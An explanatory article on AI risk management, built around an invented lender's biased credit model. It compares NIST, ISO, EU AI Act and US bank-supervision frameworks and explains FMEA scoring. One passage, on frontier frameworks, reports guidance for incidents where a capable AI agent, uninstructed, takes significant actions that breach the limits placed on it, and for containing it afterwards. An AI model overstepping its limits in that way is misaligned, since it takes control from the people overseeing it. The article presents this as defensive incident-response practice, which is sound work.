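# AI risk management: identifying harms, limiting them and preventing their recurrence

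## What is AI risk management?

AI risk management is the organised practice of finding out how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, reducing that harm, and preventing failures from recurring. Companies that build AI systems practise it, as do the banks, hospitals and public agencies that use them, the outside evaluators who test them and the regulators who supervise them. The systems range from a statistical model that scores loan applications to a general-purpose chatbot. Most of the method is older than AI and comes from engineers who worked on missiles, spacecraft and medical devices, and from bank supervisors concerned about financial models.

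### Risk and its management

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A fault that has a 1% chance of occurring this year and would wrongly deny 10,000 people a loan has the same result, 100 expected wrongful denials, as a fault that is certain to occur and would affect 100 people. The definition does not require multiplication, and it is useful to consider probability and magnitude separately because a lender can correct 100 wrongful denials within its ordinary budget, while correcting 10,000 at once might bankrupt it.

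The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". A data scientist who tests a model, a lawyer who reads the contract and a clerk who answers complaints all deal with risk. Under this definition, they manage it only if they coordinate their work, for example by making sure that the complaints reach the data scientist.

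ISO 31000, the general standard from which that definition comes, treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety standards, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. If a lender turns away someone who would have repaid, it loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. A company that considers only its own objectives can honestly rate that refusal as trivial, so the safety definition is the one to keep in mind wherever AI systems make decisions about other people.

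### An invented lender

Suppose a lender's model screens 100,000 applications a year. Half come from people who would repay, and those people belong to two groups, A and B, which could be ethnic groups, sexes or age bands. The model makes mistakes with both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| Rate of wrongful refusal | 8% | 12% |
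| Wrongful refusals at group A's rate | 3,200 | 800 |

Group B would have 400 fewer wrongful refusals if its rate matched group A's. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that group A fares worse, because it has well over twice as many wrongful refusals. A real lender could not compile this table so neatly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Using invented figures avoids that problem and makes the terms easier to define.

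*Harm* is damage to people, organisations, society or the environment. Here the refused applicants go without a loan or pay more for one elsewhere, and the lender loses 4,400 good customers. A *hazard* is a condition or property of a system that could lead to harm. Perhaps the lender trained its model on records from years when it had few customers in group B, so the model learned little about who in that group repays. The sparse data are a hazard from the day training ends, even before anyone applies for a loan. Engineers use the word in this way, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". In *Name it to tame it*, however, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is closer to what engineers would call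 a near miss.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the lender's staff install a faulty version of the model and a colleague notices before the first application arrives, that is a near miss. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions of an incident include near misses and others don't. They found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. They also leave open whether repeated harms from one model count as one incident or many, so the lender would have to decide how to count 1,200 wrongful refusals by its model. If staff count each refusal as an incident, they will tend to answer each complaint separately instead of looking for a common cause.

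A *control* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A loan officer who rereads the applications just below the cut-off makes wrongful refusals less likely, and a quick appeal makes them less severe. These controls don't help every good applicant, because some score too far below the cut-off to be reread and some never appeal. The risk that remains after controls are in place is the *residual risk*. NIST points out that it affects users and other people, and a provider that has to document it must first think it through.

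### The three tasks

The first task, identifying harms, means working out what could go wrong, for whom and how, preferably before release. The lender would compare refusal rates between groups and would also have to consider people who never use the system, such as the children of a refused applicant. NIST notes more generally that the people a system harms are not always its users.

Limiting harm means reducing its likelihood or severity to a level that the organisation has reason to accept. That level is rarely zero. NIST considers trying to eliminate all risk counterproductive, because it spreads people and money across trivial and serious problems alike. Where severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

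Preventing recurrence begins after a failure. Someone has to find the conditions that produced it, change them, and check later that the change worked. Ziosi and colleagues set out five stages of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation), and most standards add monitoring, recording and communication, which run alongside all five. None of the five stages is devoted to preventing recurrence, so it is easy to overlook. It depends on the activities that run alongside them, and an organisation could complete all five stages before launch without ever learning that an earlier failure had happened again.

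### What makes it a discipline

Plenty of organisations do all of this now and then. It becomes a discipline when they do it on terms they settled beforehand.

The first step is to set criteria for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers know these limits before they start designing. A lender could likewise decide, before it sees any results, how large a gap between groups it will tolerate. If it waits until the model is built and the launch date is set, a gap of 12% against 8% will probably start to look tolerable.

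The baseline for measuring risk also has to stay fixed. Many AI developers now judge a new model by how much risk it adds relative to a baseline, which may be their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let total risk gradually rise unnoticed. If the lender accepted any new model whose error rate for group B was at most half a percentage point higher than the last one's, that rate could rise from 12% to 15% in six releases, even though each release met the lender's rule.

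Then someone must own each risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a common tool for this called a risk register, which lists each risk with its priority, owner and mitigation plan. Naming an owner is not enough. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, takes "effective challenge" as its guiding principle. This requires critics who have an incentive to find faults in a model, the competence to recognise them and the influence to get them corrected. A junior analyst who spots the gap for group B but cannot delay the launch may have the incentive and the competence, but lacks the influence.

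Organisations need written records of risks because staff leave. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a good risk register notes the assumptions behind each entry, how staff identified the risk and what has changed since. For example, if an entry assumes that the mix of applicants stays as it was in the test year, a successor can see that the test results no longer apply once that mix changes.

Finally, risk management needs a way to feed lessons from experience back into design. Leveson (2013) estimates in *An Introduction to System Safety* that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the earliest stages of a project, when engineers settle the concept, requirements and architecture. Protective equipment added later usually costs more and works less well. The lender, for example, chose what its model should predict, and from which records, long before anyone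 counted refusals. Lessons that reach only the complaints department can't change those choices.

### Fixes, tests, principles and laws

An ad hoc fix is a response improvised for one problem, with no set procedure, search for causes or later check. For example, a creditworthy woman in group B complains about being refused a loan, and a manager reads her file and approves the loan. The other 1,199 applicants hear nothing, and the next morning the model refuses someone just like her. A framework is a written, repeatable set of steps, roles and criteria that people agree on before a problem arises. Under a framework, she should still get her loan just as fast, but a named person would also have to find out whether the same error affected other applicants and report back by a fixed date.

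Early aviation relied on something like ad hoc fixes, in an approach called *fly-fix-fly*. *The History of System Safety* recounts that designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, and the designers corrected the problem and sent it up again. This was better than the manager's override because the correction went into the aircraft. The approach worked best while aircraft were low and slow, but nuclear weapons and spacecraft had to be safe the first time. Evidence is still limited on how far AI systems resemble the slow aircraft, and on whether frameworks work better for them in practice than ad hoc fixes.

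Model testing provides evidence for risk management but cannot replace it. Test conditions differ from real use, and Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no problem does not establish that the risk is low. The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned in 2011 that a fundamentally sound model can still carry high risk if a bank applies it to something it was not built for. If a lender starts to use a mortgage model for car loans, excellent test results on mortgages are weak evidence that it will work. Even when a test is relevant, somebody has to decide whether a result of, for example, 12% is acceptable and what to do if it is not.

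Statements of ethical principle cover even less. The lender could print "We treat all applicants fairly" above the figures in the table, and nobody could prove it wrong until someone had defined "fairly" in percentages and said who must act when the figures fall short.

Legal compliance carries more force. Discrimination law, for example, binds a lender whatever its internal procedures. But the rules have gaps, including in some of the areas where AI is changing fastest. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are novel and changing rapidly. The Federal Reserve leaves the choice of controls for these tools to each bank's own risk management, so a bank can't work out which controls it needs just by following the rules. Even where the guidance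 applies, a US bank does not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

### Where the practice came from

The oldest of the three main roots is military. According to Leveson, when US engineers developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each was responsible for the reliability of a particular component and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of becoming operational. The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, which it could not do with missiles. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract, and NASA set up a similar programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

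Leveson concludes from this history that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts is broken, and this lesson applies almost unchanged to AI. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because of an interaction between the sensors in its landing legs and the software that shut down its engines, although every component worked as specified. The lender's model may likewise be doing exactly what its developers designed it to do.

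The second source of AI risk management is medical device safety. Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019), a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The standard also covers software that is itself a medical device. Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, noted that the current edition's concept of harm now extends beyond physical injury to include, for example, the loss of personal information in a security breach.

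Banking, the third root, has moved the other way. In 2011 US supervisors defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new definition covers only adverse *financial* consequences, which on a natural reading means the bank's. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models that month, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new definition, the interest the invented lender forgoes on 1,200 lost loans still counts as model risk, but it is not obvious that the losses of the 1,200 people who would have borrowed do.

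### What AI changes

In conventional software, programmers write the rules. If a program refuses the wrong people, a programmer can usually find the line responsible and rewrite it, whether the mistake is in the code or in the instruction it implements. Training a machine-learning model instead adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit past data. Nobody at the lender wrote a rule that treats group B worse, so there is often no faulty line to find. The cause may lie in the records, in the choice of what to predict or in the way staff use the score. NIST lists the opacity of such systems among the reasons their risks are hard to measure.

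An AI model's performance can also change over time, unlike that of a program that calculates interest, which will give the same answer in ten years. A model that predicts repayment is reliable only while the world resembles its training data. A recession or an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants can shift its error rate even if nobody has changed the model. The results of a test before launch therefore go out of date, which is why bank supervisors pair validation with continued monitoring.

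The third change is repetition. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer handles, and a colleague might decide differently. The model applies the same learned pattern to all 100,000 applications, and a difference of four percentage points produces 400 extra refusals a year, each of which may look normal by itself. The same fault can also affect many companies. A few general-purpose models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. If five lenders of the same size, with similar applicants, all licensed the invented model, there would be 2,000 extra refusals a year, and a person wrongly refused by one lender could expect the other four to refuse them too.

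## What do the main frameworks require?

NIST, ISO, the European Union and US bank supervisors have all published procedures that a lender could use to manage the risks of its screening model, and the largest AI developers have written their own. The texts overlap heavily on what to do before launch, which is roughly to put someone in charge, work out who could be hurt, test the system and keep records. They differ more on what must happen after a failure, with some requiring the organisation to find out why it happened and others requiring only a response.

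### The NIST framework, function by function

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its practical guidance is in a separate chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists 72 outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation may adopt only some of the outcomes, and NIST does not intend the list as a checklist or a fixed sequence, though it expects most users to set up Govern first and then start on Map.

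Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The lender would write a short policy that names the executive responsible for decisions about AI risk and sets how often someone reviews the process. It would also list the screening model in an inventory of its AI systems, plan how to retire it, and decide what to do if a supplier's data or model fails. NIST supplies no figure for risk tolerance, so the lender has to set its own. It might choose a gap of at most two percentage points between the groups' rates of wrongful refusal. With 10,000 creditworthy applicants in group B, that would permit 200 extra refusals a year, half of the 400 in the invented table. Govern also covers identifying incidents, sharing information about them, and passing criticism from outside the development team to the system's designers.

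Map covers a single system and the setting in which it is used. The lender would document the model's purpose, its users, its developers' assumptions, how staff oversee it and what limits its reliability, which here is the thin records on group B. It would estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each effect on people from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Map also includes what NIST calls construct validation, a check that the quantity a model works with represents what people care about. If the lender trained its model to predict a missed payment in the first year, it would have to consider whether that is a fair stand-in for failing to repay a loan. Map ends with an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and the lender may conclude that it does not need AI for the job.

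The Measure function turns the list of risks into results that someone can check, beginning with the most significant risks. NIST wants organisations to document any risk they cannot measure, so the lender would have to record that its rates of wrongful refusal are only estimates. The outcomes under Measure include an evaluation of fairness and bias with documented results, monitoring while the system is in use, and regular assessment by people who did not build it. Users and affected communities should also be able to report problems and appeal, and the organisation should incorporate their reports into its metrics. Appeals are important to a lender because a successful one is among the few signs it gets that a refusal was wrong. NIST does not prescribe particular tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that NIST published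 in August 2026 for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

Under Manage, the lender decides what to do about the results. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook of suggested actions, describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. The lender can reduce each high-priority risk, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it by dropping that use of the system, or accept it. The lender also documents the residual risk for users and for anyone who acquires the system. It must also give someone the responsibility and the means to switch the model off if it stops behaving as intended.

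The provisions for after launch are fairly full, covering monitoring, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and managing changes to the system. The organisation should follow a procedure when a previously unknown risk appears, tell affected communities about incidents and errors, and build measurable improvements into its updates. But none of the 72 outcomes includes investigating why an incident happened. The closest wording is in the introduction to Map, where NIST mentions identifying "broader contributing factors" in order to foresee risks. A conscientious lender would probably look for causes anyway, since it is hard to improve a model without doing so. However, a lender that never looked for the cause could still restore service, write to the applicants, log the incident as closed and truthfully report that it had achieved every outcome on incidents.

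Version 1.0 remains the current text, and in August 2026 NIST still described a revised version as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction clearly affects the Govern outcomes on workforce diversity. The outcome on fairness and bias is not on the list, but it is uncertain how the revisers will treat it. NIST has continued to add profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. It published one on generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The concept note is a plan, so operators of power grids or water systems do not yet have the finished guidance.

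### The two ISO standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two standards on this subject in 2023, with different purposes. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It keeps the ISO 31000 process, which runs from planning to mitigation. Its additions for AI include a catalogue of common sources of risk, such as the degree of automation and the quality of training data, and a mapping of the process onto the stages of a system's life. The lender could use the catalogue as a prompt when it fills in its risk register, but it could not be certified against the standard, because the standard contains no requirements.

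ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. The lender would have to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, assess how the model could affect individuals and society, audit itself and report the results to senior management. It would also have to justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex. Much of this repeats work done for NIST. In a table that matches the two texts, NIST pairs its outcome on feeding outside criticism into design with the ISO control on operation and monitoring, and its outcome on failures in third-party systems with the controls on suppliers and the allocation of responsibilities.

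ISO/IEC 42001 goes further in clause 10.2, which covers nonconformity (failure to meet a requirement) and corrective action. Suppose the lender has made its two-point tolerance a requirement, and monitoring shows a gap of four points. The lender must first bring the problem under control and deal with the consequences, perhaps by rereading recent refusals. It must then evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the cause so that the problem does not recur or appear elsewhere. To do that, it reviews what happened, determines the causes and checks for similar problems, for example in a car-loan model trained on the same records. It then takes any action needed, reviews whether the action worked, changes the management system if necessary and keeps evidence of all this.

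This is close to a complete procedure for preventing recurrence, but it starts only when someone has recorded a nonconformity. If the lender never set a tolerance, clause 10.2 applies to a gap of 12% against 8% only if the gap breaches some other requirement, such as a legal one that the lender has adopted. A certificate is also evidence about the management system, not directly about the model. An auditor would check that the lender measures the gap and follows up on it, but would not normally recalculate the refusals.

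### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law that also applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the market there. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. If the invented lender operated in the EU and had built its own model, it would be both the provider, which has most of the duties, and the deployer, which uses the system.

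Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate those risks, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a branch manager using a mortgage score to set overdraft limits. It must also evaluate any further risks that data gathered after launch reveals. It must adopt measures against the risks it has identified, and regularly review and update the whole process.

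The Act also sets an order for those measures. The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The Act contains no figure for an acceptable gap between groups, so the EU lender would have to choose one, as would a lender following NIST, but a regulator could later question the EU lender's choice. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so it might not cover a loan officer's private habit of ignoring the score for some applicants.

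Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Banks can satisfy most of it by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them, but the parts on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting still apply in full.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct the breach or withdraw, disable or recall the system. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. EU law treats freedom from discrimination by sex, ethnic origin or age as a fundamental right, so a large unexplained gap between groups defined by these traits would probably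 trigger the duty to investigate. Serious incidents trigger a separate duty to investigate, as well as reporting deadlines. Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review says include credit assessment, from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed tying the delay to the readiness of supporting measures, but legislators chose fixed dates, as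 A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, so companies know when to be ready.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. A lender must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, and privacy law often restricts the use of such data. The amendment also clarified a grace period for systems in use before the new date. The high-risk rules will generally apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly. This gives a lender with an old model an incentive to adjust the cut-off, which may leave the model outside the rules, rather than rebuild it to remove the cause of a bias, which could bring it under them.

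### US guidance for banks

American bank supervisors have worked on the problem the longest. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance under different names (SR 11-7 and Bulletin 2011-12). On 17 April 2026 both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). Under both versions, a bank should examine whether a model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The versions differ in how firmly they direct a bank that finds something wrong.

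In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that a bank should review each model at least once a year and redevelop any model whose results fell consistently outside the acceptable range. When actual outcomes fell outside the range the model had predicted, the bank should "investigate the causes that are significant in terms of magnitude or frequency" and determine whether the model left out an important factor, had some other structural error, or differed from the outcomes by chance. A structural error might be treating a short credit history as the same warning sign in everyone, when in one group it mostly reflects recent immigration.

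This was a real search for causes, but the invented lender's problem would not necessarily trigger it. The search depends on comparing predictions with outcomes, and a lender has outcomes only for the loans it made. If the model predicted that 5% of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank would investigate. The comparison would miss the 1,200 creditworthy people refused in group B. Following another passage in the 2011 text might have revealed them. That passage treated every time staff overruled a model as a sign that the model had limitations, and told banks to evaluate the reasons and monitor the rate. A manager who approved one woman's loan after she complained would have had to record why, and the bank would probably have noticed twenty similar records from group B.

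The 2026 text no longer includes the instruction to investigate causes, the passage on overrides or the yearly review. The Federal Reserve and OCC now write that when a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. One argument for the looser approach is that a small bank with two simple models gains little from an annual validation, and that a rigid procedure can turn into paperwork. The drawback is that even the largest banks no longer have written guidance to find out why a model went wrong.

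This is harder with models bought from vendors. The agencies apply the same principles to them, but acknowledge that a vendor may not disclose its code, data and methods. The bank may then be able to see that a model performs badly for some customers, but not find out why.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it covers the lender's scoring model but not a chatbot that helps people fill in applications. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of such systems, and in November it published a framework to help its examiners assess them (OCC, 2026). The framework's title refers to "super intelligence", which under a recent executive order covers what the US government used to call artificial intelligence.

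That framework has sixteen components, from defined purpose to internal audit, and its guiding idea is that controls could grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. A simple rule-based program with authority to start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. One of the framework's themes is resilience, which covers a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, though they can learn from it what examiners may look at. Many lenders will face state examiners too. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group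 published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI in September.

### Frameworks for the most capable models

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a different kind of framework. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company describes dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These frameworks cover rare and very severe harm, so a chatbot that gives worse mortgage advice to one ethnic group would not normally trigger their main safeguards. The companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them, but a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires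 large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties.

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models could pose society-wide risks. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet them. Developers that sign agree to identify, analyse and reduce these risks, to decide in advance which risks they will accept, and to report serious incidents. Incident reports must include a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs involved and the factors that led the model to produce them.

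American agencies have so far concentrated on response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It concerns incidents in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits placed on it. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They call for developers to collect, keep and analyse evidence, and to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent run again. Finding the cause is not among the ten headline practices, though analysing the evidence may well uncover it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents among the next steps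 after a meeting in May with more than 400 participants.

### The texts compared

In the table, "search for causes" means the text directs an organisation to find out why a failure happened, and "response" means the organisation may stop once it has dealt with the effects.

| Text | Whom it binds | Can anyone enforce it? | Search for causes, or only a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Nobody; any organisation may adopt it | No, unless a contract or another rule adopts it | Response, recovery and improvement |
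| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody; it is guidance | No | Advice on the risk process, with no set duty after a failure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | Auditors can withhold or withdraw a certificate | Search for causes, once someone records a nonconformity |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 17 and 20 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, with fines and orders to withdraw a system | Response to any breach; search for causes if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |
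| SR 11-7 (2011, now replaced) | Addressed to US banks, as guidance | Indirectly, through bank supervision | Search for causes when outcomes fall outside the predicted range |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Addressed to US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | No, though supervisors can act on unlawful or unsafe practices | Response, which the bank considers case by case |
| OCC framework for examiners (2026) | Nobody; OCC examiners may use it | No | Mainly detection, containment, recovery and remediation |
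| Frontier developers' own frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Mostly by the company itself; California can penalise large developers | Mainly safeguards tied to a model's abilities |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it | Indirectly, through the AI Act duties behind it | Search for causes in reports of serious incidents |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices (2026) | Nobody; meant for developers and testers of advanced agents | No | Response, with analysis of evidence |

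## How are possible harms found and ranked before a system is used?

A team starts looking for harms by describing the system and the people it affects, because it can look for harm only to people it has thought of. The lender would record the model's purpose, its users and any uses it is not meant for, as in NIST's Map function. The list of people the model affects would be longer than the list of users. Besides applicants and their families, it might include relatives who guarantee a loan and people who never apply because they have heard that the lender rejects people like them.

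The team also has to word each risk precisely enough for someone to rate it. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) recommends naming the consequence, the asset at risk, the source and the event. The word "bias" specifies none of these, so two colleagues rating it would probably be thinking of different problems. They could rate a statement such as "Because the training records contain few customers from group B, the model scores creditworthy people in that group too low, and they lose access to credit."

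### Lists, assessments and consultation

People looking for possible harms can start with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks that researchers have described and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It has grown quickly. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used an edition with 967 entries from 43 earlier frameworks, while *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,600.

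The lender could go through the domains and ask what each would mean for its own model. Discrimination is the gap for group B. The privacy risk is that someone might steal the bank statements applicants upload. Misinformation could be a refusal letter that gives the wrong reason, and malicious use could be a fraudster submitting payslips made with an image generator. Overreliance would mean loan officers who stop reading files. The remaining domains cover malfunction and social and environmental harm, such as a district where nobody can borrow. A list like this helps people remember whole categories of harm, but it doesn't show which entries apply to the lender. Popchanovska and colleagues also criticise the repository for focusing on model developers and often overlooking the needs of smaller organisations that use the models.

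An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about how a system will affect people in one setting, which makes it more specific than a general list of harms. However, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that the available templates and brainstorming tools mostly help people find fairly explicit harms connected with a system's overall purpose. Someone filling in a template about lending would probably think of unfair refusals, but would be less likely to notice that nobody checks the loan officers' work on a busy Friday.

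The people affected know things that the developers don't. A debt adviser might tell the lender that many people in group B are paid in cash, and so look poorer on a bank statement than they are. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). Several worried about who took part in their teams' discussions of risk. A product manager said that the people with the right expertise are generally outside the team, so finding them, briefing them and getting their help takes time and money. The product team has to spend that time and money when it wants to launch, which may be why teams often skip this step.

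### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) looks for harms by going through a system part by part, whereas people using lists and conversations find harms in whatever order they think of them. It began as a US military procedure in 1949, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s.

The team lists each step the system performs and every way that step could go wrong. For each of these failure modes, it writes down the effect and the cause, and scores the severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first. Here are four rows the lender might write, with invented scores.

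| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's income | Software takes monthly pay for annual pay | Good applicant looks poor and is refused | Unclear box on the form | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Score the applicant | Scores are too low for creditworthy people in group B | 400 extra refusals a year | Few past customers from group B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 504 |
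| Reread files near the cut-off | Officer confirms the refusal without opening the file | Mistake stands | Too many files per officer | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Send the result | Letter leaves out how to appeal | Mistake stands | Old template | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

A higher detection score means a lower chance of noticing the failure in time, as *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* explains. This is the score people are most likely to get backwards. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, which would move easily caught faults up the list. A misread income gets a 2 because an annual salary of 2,000 looks odd to anyone who sees it. The gap for group B gets a 9 because the lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

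That 9 is a judgement, and a more confident team might give the gap a 2, believing that its monitoring would reveal it. The product would then fall from 504 to 112, and officers not opening files would become the lender's top priority.

In a hospital study, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) examined an AI system that plans radiotherapy. They asked four language models to suggest failure modes that two earlier analyses had missed, and got 190 suggestions. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left 79, which a team of physicists, engineers and developers scored. Only three scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in one of the earlier analyses, and all three involved staff. The highest score, 360, was for a user skipping the quality check because they believed the software had already done it.

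The fourth was biased output for specific ethnic groups. The team scored it 5 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 105. A 4 for detection would have raised the product to 140, above the threshold. Clinicians at two South African centres, who reviewed the top ten, thought such errors were generally detectable when staff check a plan. That is plausible for a badly drawn outline on one patient's scan, but a clinician who corrects it may not realise that the system makes the same mistake more often with one ethnic group. A score of 3 therefore seems too optimistic for detecting the bias.

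The scores also depended heavily on who gave them. The language models gave the same 79 failures an average score of 110, while the experts gave them 36, mainly because the models rated them as more severe and harder to detect. The cut-off for high risk varies too. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 studies, three quarters of which used FMEA. The cut-offs ranged from 20 to 300, partly because some teams scored out of 5 and others out of 10. A hospital that used a cut-off of 100, as several did, would have classed the ethnic bias as high-risk.

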